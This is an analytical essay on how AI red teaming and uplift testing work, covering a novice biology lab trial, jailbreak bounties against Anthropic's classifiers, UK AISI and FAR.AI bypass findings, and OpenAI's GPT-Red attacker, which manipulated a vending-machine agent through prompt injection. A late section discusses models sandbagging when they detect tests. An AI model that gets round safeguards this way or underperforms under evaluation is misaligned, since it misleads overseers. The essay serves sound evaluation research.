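A red team can show that a model will give a harmful answer, but not whether a novice could use that answer. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what people could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They want developers to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with other available tools.

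The proposal recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. The people working alone should still have the internet, since comparing them with people who have no tools would exaggerate what the AI adds. The uplift ratio is the result for people with the AI divided by the result for people without it. If 10 percent of people complete a task without the AI and 20 percent with it, the ratio is 2. If nobody can complete it without the AI and somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite, and the proposal treats this as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

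A ratio is incomplete without the original percentages. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and a rise from 10 to 50 percent both give a ratio of 5, but among 1,000 people the first adds 4 successes and the second adds 400.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

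The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody gave them a protocol or taught them to use the equipment. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' usefulness more than the strength of their safeguards. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

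The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Very few did:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
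| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The uplift ratio for the main outcome is 0.79, so the group with AI did slightly worse, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. At the upper end, about 17 percent of novices would succeed with AI, compared with 6.6 percent without it.

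A trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if it had tripled them. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that any effect lies below a limit chosen in advance, instead of just reporting no significant difference. Their example is a ratio of 5, and the trial's confidence interval excludes that ratio but not a ratio of 2.

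The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more participants reached the stage with AI than without it, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days earlier. In an analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

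The participants also had trouble making full use of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and a novice might not notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone who knew the subject could have asked better questions and rejected more of the bad answers.

This is good evidence that a model's score on expert-written questions can overstate its value to a beginner. The trial is weaker evidence about current models, because it ended more than a year ago. To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting each one's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials only when the prediction is worrying. But developers would need many trials to work out how benchmarks relate to uplift, and this trial's failed forecasts show that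 early predictions could be unreliable.

### What paid volunteers cannot represent

Recruiting novices means an expert doesn't have to imagine how a novice would behave. GAMA similarly recommends using line pilots in cockpit tests. But line pilots do roughly the same things in a simulator as they do at work, whereas these participants had no wish to make a weapon.

The trial may in some respects underestimate what a novice adversary could achieve. Participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus, but 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A determined adversary might not give up, and might study every evening, which the trial's rules forbade. Participants also had to work alone, without email or messaging, whereas a real group could divide the work, ask an acquaintance with laboratory experience for help, or hire someone.

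Other conditions made the work easier. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, could order materials from a list and could practise openly, whereas an adversary would have to obtain the equipment without attracting attention. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, so someone who completed all of them might still be unable to carry out the whole process. These differences affect both groups, and nobody knows whether AI would help more or less with the parts that the trial left out.

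A harmless task also has to resemble the dangerous one in the right ways. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks, and suggest that the first should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on the others. That could still leave up to three-quarters unexplained, and researchers could never complete the check, because doing so would mean having people make a real weapon.

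Another difference is that the researchers randomly assigned the same number of people to attempt the tasks with and without AI, whereas outside a laboratory AI might also persuade more people to try. Suppose 100 people would attempt something without AI and 6 percent would succeed, for 6 successes. If AI left the success rate at 6 percent but raised the number of people trying to 300, there would be 18 successes, but the uplift ratio would still be 1. Participants with AI were more likely to start the tasks, which hints at this effect. But all the volunteers had already agreed to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, so the trial can't show how many other people would begin.

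The people who misuse AI also select themselves. They may be less capable than science students in Boston, or an unusual number of them may have relevant training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

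## How competent the testers are

Suppose an archive wants to know whether a visitor could learn a secret from its locked collection of Latin letters, so it hires someone to try. The tester has to get past the front desk, find the right letter among thousands and read the Latin. If the tester fails at any of these, the archive may conclude that the secret is safe, even though a better-prepared visitor could learn it.

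An AI red team needs three similar abilities: getting past the safeguards, drawing out the model's best answer, and knowing the harmful field well enough to judge that answer. Once a developer has decided which adversary to represent, it still has to find testers who match that adversary in all three.

### When one ability is missing

Testers who can't get past a model's refusals learn very little about what it knows. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked it long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it, it scored above their baseline for human experts.

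Other testers get answers but use the model badly. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two cases in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. In the first, Meta tested AI models on two kinds of software attack and reported success rates of 5 and 24 percent. Google's Project Zero then raised the rates to 100 and 76 percent with fairly simple changes to the software around the model. In the second, earlier researchers had reported a success rate of up to 40 percent on a popular set of hacking puzzles. Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, reached 92 percent after five weeks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside testers have also reportedly found greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

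Both of these weaknesses make a model look safer than it is, but a tester who doesn't know the field can err in either direction, missing a dangerous answer that looks dull or flagging a frightening one that wouldn't work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes people whose harm ratings for identical dangerous content differed by 100 points depending on the wording. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the researchers had software judge their results and acknowledged that for some goals only a specialist could tell whether an answer was harmful.

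Such specialists seem to be rare in red teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom reported doing red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Some had worked with biologists or social scientists on other projects.

One person doesn't need all three abilities. In *STAR* (2024), 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations with a model, and other people judged the conversations. Medical professionals rated those about medical rules, and professional fact-checkers rated those about public discourse.

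But a team that divides the work can still fail at any stage. Suppose a model can give dangerous help, and a team has an 80 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, then an 80 percent chance of drawing out a full answer, and then an 80 percent chance of recognising that the answer is dangerous. The team will report the danger only about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### An in-house team and outside entrants

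In March 2025, Palisade ran a hacking contest that compared its own elicitation with other people's. AI agents, which are models that software lets work through a task on their own, had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles. Palisade set the difficulty so that one of its own agents, React&Plan, would solve about half of them. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Some of them also entered a larger contest a week later:

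| AI agent | First contest (20 puzzles) | Second contest (62 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, from a start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable, from one individual | 19 | did not enter |
| Palisade's adaptation of Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |

Palisade's React&Plan came out of the same work that had raised the success rate on the earlier puzzles from 40 to 92 percent. That work had shown that other testers were underestimating AI, but Palisade then underestimated it too. In the second contest, about two-thirds of the puzzles required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have found that AI could solve 5 of the 62 puzzles, when AI could solve at least 20.

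Petrov and Volkov conclude that developers should invite outsiders to compete at elicitation. The contests support this recommendation, but they don't show that outsiders are more skilled than an in-house team. The best of several entries will usually beat any one entry chosen in advance, and the start-up had put about 500 hours into its agent. The teams may also have used different models. It is safer to conclude that a low score from one team, even a good one, is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

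### People and automated attackers

Crucible is a public website where people try to make protected AI models reveal information or break their rules. Dreadnode, the company that runs it, published data from the site in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand.

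Automation probably explains only part of the difference, because users chose how to work, and people who can write a program to attack a model may be better attackers anyway. The difference also depends on how the researchers sorted the sessions. They initially labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual, so a person who lost interest after three tries counted as a manual failure. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who used automation.

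The users' ability varied very widely, and 41.1 percent of them never solved any challenge. A developer that recruits from the public without checking ability could therefore get many testers whose failures mean almost nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares people with a specially trained AI attacker of the same name, which mainly looks for prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, web page or file so that an AI model reads them and acts against its user. OpenAI recreated an earlier contest in which people had attacked GPT-5.1 in a fixed set of scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

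The gap depends partly on the conditions. The full study, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also tested GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without this special training. It did about as well as people when it couldn't try out its attacks on the target, and much better when it could. The human figure may also be a poor guide to how well the best people do. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), open competitions attract everyone from experts to beginners, so an average can make human attackers look weaker than they are. The OpenAI researchers accept that GPT-Red isn't better in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

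A tester's ability to adapt seems to matter, whether the tester is a person or a program. When researchers replaced fixed sets of attacks with testers who adapted to each defence, defences that had looked strong could fail.

### Attackers of differing ability

*RedCodeAgent* (2025) tested the same red-teaming software with three different models against AI systems that write and run code. The attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time with the weakest model, 72 percent with the next and 74 percent with the strongest. More than a third of the weakest model's attempts to use a tool failed because its instructions were badly formatted. Some of its attacks therefore failed because of its own errors, but a reader who saw only the 58 percent might have credited the target's safeguards.

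Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. All the attackers were AI models, and the researchers first removed their safeguards so they would not refuse to take part. Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

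An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Success also fell sharply once the target's score was higher than the attacker's. The researchers summarised the typical relationship in a formula:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

The logit of a proportion *x* is the natural logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*). If the attacker and the target have the same score, the part in square brackets is zero, and the predicted success rate is about 31 percent. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8 percent on the exam. For such a person, the formula gives these results:

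| Target's exam score | Predicted share of requests on which the person succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this is right, human red teams will fail more often as models improve, even if developers put no extra work into safeguards. Their failures will then be weaker evidence about the strongest adversaries, who may attack with a highly capable AI model.

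There are good reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. An exam score is a crude measure of a person's ability to get past safeguards. The study used four attack methods, whereas people invent new ones and apply what they learn from one request to the next. Four early models in Meta's Llama family were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of Meta's safety training. The forecast is also based on AI attackers, which stand in for human red-teamers, who in turn stand in for adversaries.

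The general pattern, that more capable models make better attackers, has more support than the formula. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found it again when several models attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that attackers' success correlated more closely with their exam scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and mathematics. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that getting past safeguards depends partly on persuasion. The chemists a developer recruits to judge answers about chemical weapons may not be good at obtaining those answers.

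In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed only the model that judged the attacker's attempts. A better judge did not increase the number of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts worked, but it was better at picking out the attempt that had worked. A red team with poor judgment may likewise find a bypass and fail to notice it. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) also argues that two red teams' results can be compared only if they are judged consistently.

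### A developer that attacks its own model

A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving its testers advantages that few adversaries have. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw access, and a determined adversary can retrain it. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

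They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such detail is useful because developers often leave it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, gave one developer 75 percent for justifying that its elicitation would match that of likely attackers. The main criticism was that the policy didn't specify those attackers' resources.

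The researchers first made a version of the model that almost never refused. They then trained it further with specialist material and tools. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, that threshold concerns help for novices.

- In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3.
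- In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The model could not complete any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints, and neither could o3. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already came close to the retrained model on most of the biology tests, and it released the original model.

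The method almost completely closes the gap between testers and adversaries in getting past safeguards, because the testers removed the refusals instead of looking for a way around them. OpenAI raised the testers' level on the earlier scale of skill, so their failure to produce a highly dangerous model is evidence about more adversaries.

The elicitation gap is smaller than in most tests but still there. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few adversaries could have matched at the time, and three other techniques each added no more than four percentage points in hacking. The researchers say they may still have fallen short, partly because their training material was fairly small and included no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. They also gave the model only basic tools and did not train it on the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out earlier.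 Many of the model's hacking failures happened because it used its time poorly or gave up too soon, which better software around the model might partly correct. An adversary can also wait for better methods, because the downloaded model will still be available.

Knowledge of the field is the hardest part to assess. The researchers used biology tests that experts had helped write, but most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous work.

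METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that the company had carried out five of the six most urgent and part of the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI had thresholds for biology but did not share them, so outsiders could not tell how close the model had come to them.

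The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR to consider adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the improved model. An adversary who couldn't afford that work could then download the model.

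Retraining also mainly tests a model's capabilities, so a developer that offers its model only through its website would still need a red team to test the safeguards.

### AI systems on both sides

By 2026, OpenAI was using AI systems as red-teamers on a large scale. It trained one, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it uses for the later stages of training its main models. GPT-Red attacked a group of models while they learned to resist it, so both sides improved together. An attacker trained against only one model often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against several models encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses, and the attacks that worked on one did not always work on another. A red-teamer's success against one model is therefore an uncertain guide to success against the next.

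OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks that a user types into the conversation. The model did improve against GPT-Red, but it was trained on that attacker's methods, and a different attacker might find other weaknesses.

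OpenAI's researchers tried to allow for this by keeping some strong attacks and whole types of scenario out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of those attacks, depending on the set. The researchers had chosen unusually effective attacks, so these figures probably understate how well the model resists an ordinary attacker. But they are a better guide than the 0.05 percent figure to how it would do against a capable adversary with new ideas.

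Adversaries can use AI attackers too. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and few adversaries could afford to train an equivalent. But GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, did much better than people once it could practise on the target. As general-purpose models improve, an adversary may get a good attacker just by downloading a model and removing its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with theirs.

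On the day of release, the developer has an advantage over adversaries because it has more computing power and knows its model better, but this advantage can shrink while the model is in use. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on the exam in Panfilov's study, and the best attacker that adversaries can download scores 70 percent. The formula predicts that the attacker will succeed on about 15 percent of harmful requests. If someone publishes an attacker that scores 85 percent a year later, the prediction rises to about 45 percent, although the model and its safeguards have not changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

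This problem affects airliners less, because if line pilots become more skilled, the aircraft becomes safer and the test pilot's old result still holds.

### What amateurs can add

Some researchers would object to judging red-teamers mainly by their skill. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that involving the public in evaluations can reveal uses of AI that developers did not expect. They distinguish red teaming, which looks for failures under attack, from field testing, which shows to what extent those failures occur in regular use.

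A varied group of testers can find problems that specialists miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only to questions in Portuguese. Ten specialists who don't speak the language have no chance of discovering this. If 200 amateurs include five Portuguese speakers, each with a 10 percent chance of discovering it, the group has about a 41 percent chance. The practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* stressed that what counts as harmful depends on law, language and culture, so a specialist in computer security may overlook harms that other people would recognise.

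In Palisade's first contest, one person with 17 hours of preparation solved as many puzzles as the start-up. Panfilov and colleagues note that people have discovered several kinds of attack that automated methods don't produce on their own, and that these often work on many models. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human red-teamers' judgment, and warns that it could limit their chances to develop expertise.

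But this evidence supports using testers with different knowledge more than using testers with little skill. The individual in Palisade's contest modified existing hacking software and wrote separate instructions for different types of puzzle, which takes more than a beginner's skill. None of these studies gave specialists and amateurs the same target, time and scoring and then counted what only the amateurs found. Until one does, it makes sense to add a varied group of amateurs to a team of specialists, and to give little weight to the amateurs' failures.

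### When a model behaves differently in a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A more skilled technician following the same procedure would have got the same false result. Test pilots rarely have to worry about this problem, because an aircraft doesn't behave differently when a flight is a test.

An AI model may pick up similar behaviour from its training without anyone intending it. If something in a request shows that it comes from a test, the model may refuse more readily than it would with a real user, or do worse on a task than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Sandbagging could mislead a tester with all three abilities, because the tester would see the same low score that a weak model would get.

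Testers can make their requests look more like ordinary use and check whether the results change. Retraining like OpenAI's may also help, because it rewards the model for doing well, but testers can reward a good answer only if they can recognise one. Panfilov and colleagues expect sandbagging to become a bigger problem as developers rely more on AI red-teamers, since the attacking model might underperform too. The developer might then credit the safeguards for the attack's failure.

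## How much effort the testers spend, and how much adversaries can

A competent red team can miss a bypass because people may spend far more time attacking a model after its release than the testers did before it. Similarly, a skilled proofreader who has one afternoon for a 500-page novel will miss some errors that readers, who together spend thousands of hours on the book, will find in the first week.

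Testers report different mixtures of hours, attempts, computing power and money, and they work under conditions that can matter more than the totals.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

The most detailed figures come from tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company first ran a closed bounty, a programme that pays invited testers for the faults they find. A tester could earn up to $15,000 by using a single method to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a general bypass. However, the prototype they tested refused so many harmless requests that it might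 not have been practical to use.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get an AI model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It estimated that the 339 people who got at least one answer spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a general bypass and that another's was borderline. Counting everyone who tried, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the challenge.

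Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report Anthropic's tests of four versions of the system. A general bypass had to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The researchers also counted serious bypasses, which did this for at least six questions:

| Version | Attempts | Serious bypasses | General bypasses among them | Hours to find |
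|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average for a general bypass |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 for the general bypass |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average for a serious bypass |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 for the serious bypass |

The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the testers also made the fewest attempts on it. They found no general bypass in 198,000 attempts, which is weak evidence of improvement. The previous generation had about one per 174,000 attempts, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would produce none about 32 percent of the time. The number of serious bypasses is slightly better evidence, because at the previous generation's rate there would be about a 12 percent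 chance of finding no more than one.

The third version shows that a bounty can miss a general bypass that exists. No participant found one, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What a public bounty buys

A bounty can attract a lot of work for little money, because the developer pays only for success. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who completed the public challenge. That is about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, or at most $5.50 an hour counting everyone's time. Three months later, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a general bypass of an updated system and gave participants access to it before release.

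But many of these hours came from people who soon stopped. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours each, and everyone else averaged roughly half an hour. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four who finished each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Reporting only the total of 10,000 hours would make the test sound more thorough than it was.

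The closed bounty has the same weakness. Its participants spent about 16 hours on average, half the time the fastest finisher of the public challenge needed. The comparison is rough because they faced a different version and different questions, but it suggests that many of them may have stopped before they had learned enough to succeed.

### Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government organisation whose experts attack AI models with the developers' cooperation. UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that it found a general bypass for every system it tested.

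It compares two systems, released six months apart, that its experts attacked to get help with biological misuse. The first attack took 10 minutes of expert time and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. However, in the first attack the expert found and applied a bypass that was already public, while the second attack required a new one. The figures therefore suggest that the second developer had blocked the use of public bypasses, but they don't show that inventing a bypass had become 40 times harder.

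The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), summarizing a talk by UK AISI's Xander Davies, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that tests only its best-protected subject may therefore learn little about the others. Open-weight models were also 15 times easier to attack than models that users reach only through the developer.

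UK AISI attributes most of the differences to the effort developers put into safeguards. In a public attack contest, general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in the models' resistance. This is a reason to be cautious about Panfilov's formula from the previous section, which predicts that models become harder to attack as their exam scores rise.

### Effort reported in 2026

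Tests of newer models have used more people, more computing power or both. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a general bypass for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says these included requests that took several exchanges.

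OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for the next model family, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours searching automatically for general bypasses. The A100 is a chip used for AI, and 1,000 of them would need about a month to do this much computing. OpenAI also used expert and external testers. Citing the same card, the security vendor Penligent reports that UK AISI found general bypasses for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The automated search evidently had not found or removed every general bypass that a few experts could find.

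Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards without finding a general bypass. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it.

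Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find them too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the episode as showing that people had overcome the restriction on cyberattacks within days. The two accounts partly differ over what counts as failure. Thousands of hours of testing without a general bypass are no evidence against narrow ones, and Anthropic had said at release that narrow ones probably existed.

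Money gives another comparison. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes attacking four models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques:

| Model | Cost of finding a general bypass | General bypasses found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | About $58 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | 0 |
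| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | 0 |

These figures are useful because the same team applied the same method to every model. They also show that an adversary may not need much effort even if their first-choice model is well protected, since they might be able to use another developer's model instead. But an easy bypass helps them less if the second model is less capable.

### Why hours from different teams are not interchangeable

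FAR.AI found no general bypass for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had reportedly found several for GPT-5.6 before launch. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI combined published techniques, while UK AISI's testers could develop their own. By the time FAR.AI tested the model, OpenAI had also dealt with the specific bypasses that UK AISI had reported. So neither $14,200 nor "a few hours" is the money or time needed to defeat the model in general.

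Several other differences affect the figures:

- **Whose time counts.** UK AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 are the time spent on a successful attack. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge include the time of 335 people who didn't finish. The four finishers needed 50 hours on average, but there were about 925 hours of collective work for each of them.
- **How testers measure time.** Participants reported the 27 hours for Anthropic's previous generation themselves. Anthropic estimated the 1,736 hours for the final version from records of activity in five-minute blocks, which would miss time spent thinking or reading away from the model.
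- **What counts as success.** Anthropic's final test required answers to all eight questions with at least half of an unprotected model's detail. FAR.AI required success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject.
- **What help the testers get.** In Anthropic's public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real adversary would have to follow the instructions to find out.

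Counting attempts instead of hours is still a poor measure of effort, because some attempts are much more likely to succeed than others. When FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations of techniques yielded 63 general bypasses, while 500 attacks guided by experts yielded 385, about 12 times the rate. A developer that reported 10,000 attempts without saying who or what chose them would leave out most of what a reader needs to judge the testing.

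Computing time is also not a substitute for people's time. Running ten thousand copies of one unsuccessful idea takes a lot of computing time, but the developer may learn no more from them than from the first ten.

### A 1,000-hour test and 50,000 hours of attacks

A red team would have too few hours even if every hour were equally valuable. Suppose skilled people need 2,000 hours on average to find a general bypass, and they are equally likely to find one in any hour. The chance that a red team finds none in *h* hours is then *e* to the power of −*h* / 2,000, where *e* is about 2.718.

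The chance that a 1,000-hour test finds no general bypass is *e* to the power of −0.5, or about 61 percent. The safeguards would therefore pass more often than not, even though a general bypass exists and people could find it. The red team would have to work for about 6,000 hours to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Suppose skilled people spend 50,000 hours attacking the model in the first year after release. They would average 50,000 / 2,000 = 25 finds. If they spread their work evenly over the year, the first find would come after about two weeks on average.

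Adversaries would spend 50,000 hours on a model with 500 million users if just one skilled person in every 100,000 users spent ten hours attacking it. An organised group can also spend more time than many red teams. The attacker in the European code's glossary has ten experienced professionals for several months. If each worked 160 hours a month for three months, they would spend 4,800 hours, more than the 339 participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent together.

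In practice, the developer doesn't know that the average is 2,000 hours. If a red team finds nothing in 1,000 hours, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only averages below about 334 hours. An average of 334 hours would still mean about 150 finds in 50,000 hours, so the test rules out a very weak safeguard but doesn't show that adversaries will fail.

### Whether the rate is constant

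Anthropic's public challenge suggests that an attacker is more likely to succeed in a late hour than in an early one. All four people who finished the challenge needed at least 33 hours. Participants spent 3,700 hours in total but averaged only 11 each, so probably more than half of those hours fell within a participant's first 33. If exactly half did, and every hour was equally likely to produce a finisher, the chance that all four would finish after their first 33 hours would be one in 16.

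The finish dates also suggest that the rate wasn't constant. If each of the seven days had been equally likely to produce a finisher, the chance that all four would finish in the last two days would be about 0.7 percent. However, the amount of work may have changed during the week, because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. The task also had eight stages, so nobody could finish at once. These calculations give a reason to doubt a constant rate, but four finishers are too few to estimate how the rate changed.

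The obvious explanation is that participants learned what the classifiers blocked and could use each attempt to improve the next. If so, 20 people who work 50 hours each are likely to find more ways past the classifiers than 100 people who work 10 hours each, although both groups spend 1,000 hours. A developer can account for this by reporting each tester's hours as well as the total.

Other changes lower the rate. Testers probably find the easiest bypasses first, and once a developer repairs those, the rest may take longer to find. The 25 finds in the example might also include the same bypass several times. But the rate could rise sharply when someone publishes a new technique or a better AI attacker becomes available. Anthropic expects attackers to adapt as classifiers become more common.

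The figure of 25 therefore shouldn't serve as a forecast. The comparison between 1,000 and 50,000 hours is more reliable, because the difference matters unless later hours are much less productive than the red team's.

### Discovering a bypass and reusing one

Most adversaries will never spend 2,000 hours, or even 33, looking for a bypass. Their success may depend on whether they can reuse one that somebody else has found and shared. In UK AISI's comparison, the 10 minutes went mostly to applying a bypass that somebody had already shared, while the seven hours went to finding a new one.

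Suppose a red team needs 2,000 hours on average to discover a bypass, and an adversary has 20 hours to spare. Even with the red team's skill, the adversary would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one. If someone then shares a bypass that takes 10 minutes to adapt to each new question, the adversary can get answers to 30 questions in five hours. Discovering a bypass still takes as long as before, but that no longer protects the model from this person.

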